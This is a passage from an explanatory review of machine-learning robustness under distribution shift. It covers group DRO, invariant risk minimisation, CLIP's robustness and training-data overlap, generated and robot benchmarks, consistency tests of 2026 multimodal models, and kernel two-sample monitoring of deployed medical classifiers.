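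Published scores for these methods are hard to reproduce. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (November 2026) used five methods to fit last layers on the same frozen features, and its results differed greatly from the published figures. Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84% across its settings. The paper used a deliberately simple training setup and a different evaluation set, which may explain much of the gap. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still lists the original papers' figures of 91.4% for group DRO and 86.7% for Just Train Twice, so comparisons in new papers may reflect old differences in tuning.

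### Invariant risk minimisation

The group methods require someone to name the misleading cue. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires only that developers know which domain each training example came from, such as which hospital. It looks for features φ that allow one predictor w to be the best possible in every domain at once. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective as

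min over φ and w of Σ_e L_e(w ∘ φ)

subject to: in every domain e, no other predictor using φ has a lower loss than w

where L_e is the average loss in domain e and w ∘ φ means applying w to the features.

Suppose two wildlife parks supply equally many pictures of birds, and half the pictures from each park show waterbirds. The bird's shape indicates the right class in 75% of the pictures at both parks. The background, independently of the shape, indicates the right class in 90% of pictures at park A and 80% at park B, or 85% overall. The most accurate rule for the combined data is therefore to classify by background alone. That rule would be only 10% accurate at a third park where the background indicates the right class in 10% of pictures.

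The background doesn't meet the condition above. The best predictor based on background would give a bird on water a 90% chance of being a waterbird at park A and an 80% chance at park B, so no single predictor is best at both. The best predictor based on shape gives 75% at both parks, so invariant risk minimisation would choose shape. At the third park, the shape predictor would still be right 75% of the time.

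Checking every alternative predictor is impractical for a neural network, so the usual version uses a penalty. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) writes it as

Σ_e [ L_e(h) + α ( dL_e(t·h)/dt at t = 1 )² ]

where h is the model's output, t multiplies that output and α sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether more confident or less confident predictions would lower the loss in domain e. In the example, a background rule fitted to both parks assigns a probability of 85%. It is too cautious for park A and too confident for park B, so the derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087. They cancel in ordinary training, but their squares don't. For the shape rule, both derivatives are zero.

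### When invariance fails

The method depends on misleading cues being more reliable in some training domains than in others. If the background predicted the correct label in 90% of pictures at both parks, the method could not identify it as misleading.

Misleading cues can also offset one another, so that a combination of them looks reliable in every training domain. Suppose that the brightness of the photograph also hints at the class, correctly in 80% of pictures at park A and 90% at park B, independently of the other cues. Both background and brightness are then right in 72% of pictures at each park, and both are wrong in 2%, so the number of these two cues that point to "waterbird" predicts the label equally well at both parks. A rule that uses only this number meets the condition and is right 85% of the time, which makes it more attractive than shape. A third training park where both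 cues were less reliable would show that the rule's accuracy varies, but each additional misleading cue may require another domain.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can have an almost-zero penalty and still fail to follow the invariant rule in new domains. The proof constructs a model that follows the invariant rule on nearly all of the training data and the ordinary rule everywhere else. Developers compute the penalty on training data, so it stays near zero for this model. In domains far enough from all the training domains, where the method's protection would be most useful, the model behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained one.

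A useful invariant predictor must also exist. In the earlier pneumonia example, the faint shadow was a real sign of disease, but the probability of disease given the shadow changed with the disease rate. Under the strict condition, neither the shadow nor the metal marker in the corner is invariant. Balancing the classes within each hospital would fix this case, but not one where the hospitals diagnose pneumonia differently.

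Optimisation is a further problem for invariant risk minimisation. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tested the method on coloured digits, where colour stands in for the background. In one version, a model trained the ordinary way had a loss of 0.13 in training and 0.73 in testing, while an ideal model had 0.22 and 0.24. Invariant risk minimisation had a loss of 0.69 in both. That equals ln 2, the loss of a model that gives each of two classes a 50% chance whatever the input, which makes its predictions invariant but useless. A different way of enforcing the same condition lowered the test loss to 0.47, and the paper's modified principle lowered it to 0.29. Part of invariant risk minimisation's poor record may therefore come from how researchers have implemented it.

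### DomainBed, WILDS and the choice of a model

By 2020, researchers had claimed that many specialised methods beat ordinary training on unfamiliar domains, but they had tested them with different networks, tuning and rules for choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the methods under common conditions, with equal tuning effort, on DomainBed, a benchmark that includes photographs, drawings and other image collections. Carefully run ordinary training matched the specialised methods.

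DomainBed also drew attention to how developers choose a model when they have no data from the new setting. Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training, and the best values depend on the shift. A company with X-rays from three hospitals has these options:

- It can test on new X-rays from the same three hospitals. This favours models that exploit shortcuts.
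- It can train on two hospitals and test on the third. This imitates an unfamiliar hospital, but the third may not resemble the ones that will use the detector, and the company has less data to train on.
- It can test on labelled X-rays from the new hospital, in which case the setting is no longer unknown.

On Waterbirds, a developer who picked the model with the best average accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison would choose ordinary training over group DRO and lose almost 28 points of worst-group accuracy. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. Ordinary training scored 73.5% when they chose the model by worst-group accuracy, so group labels were more valuable for choosing a model than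 for training one.

The Waterbirds validation set makes the choice unusually easy because its backgrounds are balanced like those of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that developers would normally set aside a random part of their training data. A random sample of 1,199 Waterbirds training images would include only about 14 waterbirds on land, so one extra mistake would lower the accuracy on that group by about seven percentage points.

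In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) partly solved the problem of choosing a model without group labels. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and tested several selection rules. Choosing by overall accuracy gave worst-group accuracy that was on average 15.0 points lower than that of the best model chosen in hindsight. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary class labels, reduced this gap to 1.8 points. This rule probably works because the worst group often belongs to the class that the model handles worst, so it might fail where a model does badly on a small part of a class and well on the rest.

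WILDS, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, moved testing from artificial shifts to natural ones. Its datasets include Camelyon17, which contains tissue images, and CivilComments, which contains online comments that models classify as toxic or not. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the WILDS tests showed that invariant risk minimisation tends to perform poorly under real shifts.

### The case for specialised methods

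Supporters of specialised methods can point out that a tie on average may hide large gains on particular kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the main type of shift and balanced only the last layer of each network. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| Main type of shift | Change from balancing the last layer |
|---|---|
| A misleading cue, as in Waterbirds | +8.1 points |
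| Some classes are rare | +11.9 points |
| Some attributes are rare | 0.0 points |
| Some attributes are absent from training | −0.4 points |

The benefits can be large in medicine. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%, while last-layer retraining reached 75.8%. Giving rare classes more weight reached 73.7%, so most of this gain didn't require a sophisticated method. Where some attributes were rare, balancing the data while the network learned its features added 1.1 points. This contradicts the view that ordinary training always learns good enough features.

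None of the balancing strategies helped when the test data contained attributes absent from training. On Living17, where the test animals belong to subtypes of each class that were absent from training, ordinary training scored 27.7% and the best of the 20 methods scored 33.1%.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. A hospital using such a model could therefore find more cases in a neglected group of patients but also get more false alarms.

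Group DRO also assumes that the distribution of data within each group stays the same between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods became notably less accurate. The paper's method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them, kept its accuracy.

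Enforcing invariance has also helped in anomaly detection, where a model sees only normal examples during training and has to flag unusual ones later. Carvalho and colleagues penalised differences between the features of normal examples from different domains. The penalty improved all six detection methods they tested under shift, on tasks that included Camelyon17. The DomainBed and WILDS results don't contradict this, because they come from models trained on labelled examples of every class.

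### Tabular foundation models

The newest work applies group DRO to foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN, which learn from many datasets in advance and then predict a new row's label by comparing it with labelled rows. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, published in October 2026, adapted TabPFN-3 without any group labels:

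1. Compute TabPFN's internal representation of each training row.
2. Within each class, divide the representations into clusters and treat each cluster as a group.
3. Use group DRO to train a small component that controls how much each labelled row counts towards a prediction, and leave the rest of the model fixed.

The component has 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the model. In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, it changed which rows the model relied on. Before adaptation, a typical row from a small group got 23% of its prediction from labelled rows of its own group, and afterwards it got 56%. For rows from the large groups, the share fell from 97% to 64%.

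On five standard datasets covering subjects such as income and online shopping, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Average accuracy over all groups, weighting each group equally, rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. Training the same small component with the ordinary objective left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%, so the gain came from group DRO, not the extra training. An older method that also applies group DRO to clusters, but without a foundation model, reached 62.9%. Since the clusters lie within classes, some of the gain may come from giving rare classes more influence.

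The gains were smaller on US census records, where the task was to predict income. For models trained and tested in the same state, average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. For models trained in one state and tested in another, it rose from 64.2% to 68.3%. A variant that forms several subsets of the training data and prepares for different mixtures of the predictions they support raised the latter figure to 71.9%. Both versions did worse than the original model when trained in Massachusetts and tested either there or in Michigan.

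Reweighting people already in the table can't add information the table lacks, such as the English proficiency column that the Californian income model needed in Puerto Rico.

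## Does larger and more varied training data remove the problem?

Besides using balancing, reweighting or invariance penalties with existing data, developers can collect more data. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images lose much less accuracy on unfamiliar pictures than models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. This is partly because the web collections already contain pictures like those in the tests.

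### Five natural tests

Researchers usually measure the effect with new pictures of objects from ImageNet's classes, so that they can test an ImageNet classifier without retraining it. The pictures are unaltered, unlike the noisy and blurred ones in ImageNet-C.

| Test | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure with small differences in how crowdworkers selected them |
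| ObjectNet | Objects photographed from random viewpoints, in random rotations and on random backgrounds |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified |

ObjectNet is partly a geometric test, but rotated copies of ordinary photographs can't supply its new viewpoints.

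ImageNet-A is unusual because its images were selected for being misclassified by a particular model, ResNet-50. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A low score on ImageNet-A may therefore mainly indicate that a model makes the same mistakes as ResNet-50.

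### Effective robustness

A better classifier usually does better on every test, which makes it hard to tell whether a method helps with the shift itself. Taori and colleagues dealt with this by plotting the ImageNet accuracy of 78 ordinary models against their accuracy on each new test. For ImageNet-V2, the points lay almost exactly on a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

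ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here acc_old is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet, acc_new is its accuracy on the new test, and β is the accuracy the line predicts. If the line predicts 68% for a model that scores 80% on ImageNet, and the model gets 71% on the new test, its effective robustness is three percentage points. The line is straight only after each accuracy a is converted to ln(a / (1 − a)). On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%.

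A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate on new images than a model with lower effective robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new images and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images when a method is added to a given model.

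A training method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 with standard training.

Some papers use "effective robustness" to mean the ratio acc_new / acc_old. Suppose model A falls from 80% to 40% and model B from 90% to 48%, where the line predicts 38% for A and 50% for B. B has the higher ratio (0.53 against 0.50), but A scores higher under the original definition (two points above the line against two below).

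This happened in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026), which trained networks to copy where another network directs its attention. Across 15 runs that stopped at different times, the ratio rose with the length of training (correlation 0.978). Under the original definition, the correlation was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models set the baseline. Longer training raised accuracy on the new tests, but by less than the line predicted. The baseline is uncertain because it rests on at most 24 models with similar ImageNet-type accuracy.

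### Before and after CLIP

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special augmentation. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness on the natural tests. Effective robustness on corrupted images was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, with a correlation of only 0.24. Some methods did better, such as the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which was 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R.

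More training data helped more often, but not reliably. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line on one or more of the natural tests, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above. A network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection was 0.2 points below it. At best, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

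In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match, so it needs no ImageNet training. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12.

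Part of that difference could come from the comparison. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage on the ImageNet test because it was trained on similar images, whereas CLIP wasn't trained specifically for either test. But this can't explain CLIP's results on drawings, where its accuracy is tens of points above the line.

### Captions, quantity and variety

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used for classification, and the training objective.

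To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on these images with the captions, as CLIP does, and another with ordinary class labels. Both roughly followed the ImageNet line, so training with captions added no robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as labels. This method needed no language model but matched the accuracy of CLIP training on the same pictures. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse images. They think captions help indirectly, by letting developers use varied web pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

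The evidence against a benefit from captions is limited because the best caption-trained network in the ImageNet experiment got only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The experiment would therefore have missed a benefit that appears only in more accurate models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, and noted that models trained to combine images and language in other ways were also robust.

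The number of images seems to matter less than their variety. When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set by factors of 2 to 32, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. A larger sample of the same kind therefore improves performance on new data only as much as it improves performance on the old data. The experiment covers only sets smaller than ImageNet, so the pattern could differ at web scale.

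### A shift of known size

Web collections differ in so many ways that researchers can't easily vary quantity and variety separately. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, did so with generated images. Their image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and similar lists give similar pictures. They could therefore choose which region of the generator's range to use for training and which for testing. They define the intensity of a shift as

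I = 1 − |training region ∩ test region| / |test region|

The intensity of a shift is the share of the test region that the training region doesn't cover. In one experiment, the training region was half of a high-dimensional sphere, and the test region was the same half rotated by some angle. A rotation of 45 degrees leaves a quarter of the test region uncovered, so the intensity is 0.25.

The pictures resembled those in CIFAR-10 and looked much the same to people after the shift, but every network tested lost accuracy as the shift grew. For a small convolutional network, training on twice as many pictures from the same region left the drop essentially unchanged, while training on pictures from the whole sphere removed it.

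The last result shows that training on the whole range solves the problem, but the test then no longer takes the network outside its training range. The result therefore doesn't show that variety in one part of the range prepares a network for another part. Augmenting the data with random changes to colour, shape and position raised accuracy and slowed its decline, but Friedman and Chowers still found a drop of around 10%.

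In the pneumonia example, another 1,000 patients from the first hospital would be like the doubled training set. X-rays from twenty other hospitals would widen the coverage, though a scanner that none of them used could still cause errors.

### Near-copies of the test images

CLIP's success may depend on how closely its training images resemble the test images. Its training data have never been public, so researchers study versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures have near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The LAION-trained model correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of the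 sketches least similar to LAION's images.

To test whether this similarity explained the overall score, they made LAION as unlike each test as ImageNet is:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining pictures plus ImageNet's training set.

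They started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models.

| LAION pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
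| Too similar to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The full CLIP model scored about 36 points higher than that, and removing the similar pictures from its training data reduced this lead by only 5.4 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies explain some of the lead, but that the size and diversity of the data must explain most of it.

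### Removing a whole style

The team acknowledged a gap in the procedure. It removed the sketches of dogs that looked most like those in the test set, but left many other sketches. A model could still learn how drawings work from sketches of cats, and what dogs look like from photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed the gap by removing the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous. They counted images with fine, realistic texture as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and paintings, as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images selected for each category belonged there.

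At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Even after the largest removal in the 2023 experiment, about 12 million renditions remained, more than nine times the number of images in ImageNet's entire training set.

The team then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural images. This model did markedly worse on drawings and other renditions than CLIP models trained on the mixed collection. They conclude that the apparent ability of web-scale models to generalise to new styles is largely an illusion, although training on one style helped somewhat with the other. Some renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural, since 2% of 57 million is more than a million images, so the model's true ability to handle an entirely new style may be even lower.

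Together, the two studies indicate that CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of each test sketch, but that much of its skill with sketches depends on having trained on other sketches. Training on similar images explains less of CLIP's robustness on tests made of photographs. LAION is no closer than ImageNet to ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-A by the 2023 study's measure of similarity, and removing the most similar pictures from the training data hardly changed the scores on those tests. CLIP's robustness on these tests is better evidence than its skill with sketches that variety itself helps.

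The result also casts doubt on older scores. In several standard tests, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite style, so a model could gain some points without handling the intended shift.

### Shifts that grow gradually

Nobody can inspect all of a web-scale collection by eye, so some researchers generate test images whose differences they control. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) was built to measure how models fail as a realistic change becomes stronger, for example as light snow becomes heavy. It includes 14 changes of weather and style, each at five levels of severity.

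They start with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and train a small add-on for each combination of class and change. If θ stands for the generator's parameters and Δ for the add-on, then

θ* = θ + s · Δ

where s sets the strength of the change. Starting from the same random noise, a larger s gives roughly the same scene with more snow. The add-on stays off during the early steps of generation, which fix the layout of the picture.

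A strong change can destroy the object in an image, and wrong answers on such images don't measure the classifier's robustness. The team's filter caught 88% of these failed images and wrongly discarded 12% of good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those were difficult, so removing them made classifiers look more robust than they were.

Among more than 40 classifiers, the ranking depended on the type and severity of the change, so testing at only one severity can lead to choosing the wrong model. Pretraining without labels also gave more robust models than pretraining with labels on a larger dataset, which is further evidence that dataset size isn't decisive. But the benchmark's images may still be familiar to web-trained models, because Stable Diffusion, which generated them, also learned what snow and cartoons look like from web images.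 ResNet-50 classified only 74% of the unshifted generated images correctly, so some errors come from the generator.

### Simple questions in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 answer questions about images as well as text, and nobody outside the companies that built them knows exactly what data they trained on. Outside researchers therefore can't say with confidence which questions are new to a model, but they can still test whether a model that solves a problem once solves it every time.

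Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original and three variants, which change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of the image but require the same reasoning. Every model answered each question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the estimated chance that four answers in a row would all be correct is

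c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

One mistake in six answers lowers this value from 100% to 33%. The family score is the chance that all 16 answers are correct, calculated by multiplying the values for the four questions.

| Model | One answer correct | Four of four on one question | Sixteen of sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
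| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on whole families. Much of the gap comes from requiring every answer in a family to be correct. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 16 right only 85% of the time.

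The scores also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the study used only questions that at least one of several models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models. They answered each question once and didn't see the variants, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

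When a model answers the identical question correctly five times and wrongly once, the inconsistency comes from randomness in how it produces its answers, not from distribution shift, because the input hasn't changed. Kelly and colleagues attribute, on average, about half of the lost family score to this randomness and half to questions that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.9% when one correct answer in four was enough and 97.5% when all four had to be right, so most of its losses come from a few questions that it fails almost every time.

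Rewording alone did little harm. The top 12 models' scores on the originals and the variants differed by at most 4.5 points. But certain variants caused many models to fail. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 18 models' 108 answers to it, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Models from different companies are unlikely to share random errors, so something about that variant must be hard for them.

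About 8% of wrong answers appear to involve the shortcuts described earlier. In these cases, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, according to an AI judge whose labels the authors only spot-checked. The usual wording of a riddle predicts its usual answer almost everywhere on the web, but not when someone alters the key condition.

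Misread images accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less on visual tasks than on text. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

### Robots

Robots offer a clearer test of distribution shift because researchers can change the scene while keeping the task the same. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot control models on eight simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It includes 22 changes made before the robot starts, such as moving an object or recalibrating a camera, and 20 that occur while the robot is working.

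Without changes, the models succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time. Changes made before the task lowered this to between 33.9% and 71.2%, and changes during the task lowered it to between 35.3% and 81.8%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success under changes. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on the original tasks (97.8% vs. 93.3%), but less often when the scene changed before the task (55.9% vs. 66.7%).

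Some failures show a new form of positional bias. After an object had been moved, models still reached for its usual place and made the motions of grasping it, though it was no longer there. They also moved in nearly the same way when meaningless text replaced the instruction. When the benchmark reworded instructions, 15 of the 17 models still succeeded more than 80% of the time, but this good result is harder to interpret because a robot that barely uses the instruction would also pass that test.

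Combined changes had a much larger effect than separate ones. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other models scored between 9% and 13%. Since 12.5% equals one task in eight, the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for all of these models, and the scores would then be a poor measure of how the models differ.

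More varied training helped in some cases. A version of the model OpenVLA-OFT trained on altered scenes from an earlier robustness benchmark averaged 59.2% under the changes made beforehand, compared with 59.3% for a version trained only on the original tasks. Training on the same kinds of change as in the test worked better. Ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks raised π0.5's average success under five kinds of change from 47.9% to 70.1%.

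Over two-thirds of that gain came from one kind of change, an obstacle in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a recalibrated camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, even though the training included recalibrated cameras.

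## Can a harmful shift be noticed and corrected during use?

Even broad training data leave gaps, so a hospital or company also has to check a model while using it. Confirmed diagnoses may take weeks to arrive, and some patients never get one. Most automatic monitors therefore use no labels and compare incoming data with a reference batch from a time or place where the model worked well.

### Comparing two batches

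Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed a widely used test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as

k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / σ )

This is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. For reference inputs x and new inputs y, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

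MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The formula adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by sampling error, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose two reference images have brightness 0 and 1, two new ones have brightness 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The similarity is 0.37 within each batch and averages 0.10 between them, so MMD² is 0.53. A permutation test shows whether such a value is unusually large:

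1. Pool the two batches.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into two batches of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the shuffled batches.
4. Repeat this B times, and let b be the number of results at least as large as the real one.
5. Raise an alarm if (1 + b) / (1 + B) is 0.05 or less.

If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds for samples of any size. But small samples may never trigger an alarm. Four images can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the real split would have the largest value a third of the time by chance, which is too often to meet the 5% limit.

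Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital ran it every day for 30 days, on independent batches and with no shift, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential methods limit this risk over the whole period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses one to test for harm, defined as a rise in the model's average loss since deployment above its level in normal conditions.

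Kernel tests lose power on raw images because each image consists of many thousands of numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore reduced each image to a short list of numbers before testing. Comparing the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best at detecting many artificial shifts in small images. Any such reduction can hide a change, because different images may produce the same list.

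### Changed data, changed outputs and more errors

An alarm shows that the data changed, but not whether the change affects the model's outputs or causes more errors. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) tests for these two effects separately on chest X-rays.

One experiment used two public networks of the same design, trained on different X-ray collections, to detect five findings in NIH images. The images were altered in ten ways, including brightness, noise, blur, rotation and a covered centre, each at three strengths, giving 30 conditions. For each condition, two monitors compared 200 unaltered reference images with 200 altered images using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and 999 permutations. One monitor compared the network's internal features and the other compared its output scores.

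To separate a change in the data from a change in the outputs, they altered the features directly. The last layer of each network computes its scores z from the features h by

z = W h + b

If a change δ to the features h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so every output stays the same. For example, if a score is the sum of two features, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other leaves it unchanged. These networks have 1,024 features and only 11 working outputs, so many such changes exist.

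Badea and colleagues made changes of this kind at three sizes in both networks. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the output monitor in none. The feature alarms correctly detected a change in the features, but the networks' predictions and errors stayed the same. The changes were realistic in size, because their MMD values fell within the range that the altered images produced.

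The output monitor can also catch shifts that the feature monitor misses. In a later experiment with two other networks, the team changed the features so that every output score rose by a fixed amount. The feature monitor missed all six of these changes, while the output monitor caught the four larger ones, which also made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

On altered images, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of network and condition, and the output monitor did so in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised a false alarm in only one or two of 30 tests. Most of the alterations therefore changed the features, but typically about 87% of the squared size of the change was in directions that do not affect the five outputs.

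The team then tested which signals predict harm. They measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). They fitted the relation between each signal and the harm on nine types of alteration in one network, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth type in the other network. The table shows each signal's prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm, so a value below 1 is better than that guess.

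| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUC | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average output probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in average output scores | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD of output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Change in average features | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD of features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The best signal for the Brier score was the worst for the other two measures. The Brier score depends on the predicted probabilities themselves, which favors a signal that tracks them, while the AUC depends only on how those probabilities rank the patients. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a monitor. Only the Brier comparison included a test of statistical significance, and the results for the three output signals were significant.

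Both original networks were weak, with average AUCs on unaltered images of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the team had set in advance. The team kept them anyway and limited its claims. The control gave the same result with the two networks in the later experiment, which reached 0.765 and 0.772. That result follows from algebra and doesn't depend on accuracy. The ranking of signals is less certain, because with the later networks, feature signals also predicted the rise in Brier score better than guessing did. All 30 conditions were artificial, so the ranking could differ again for a real change of scanner or patients.

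### Estimating accuracy without labels

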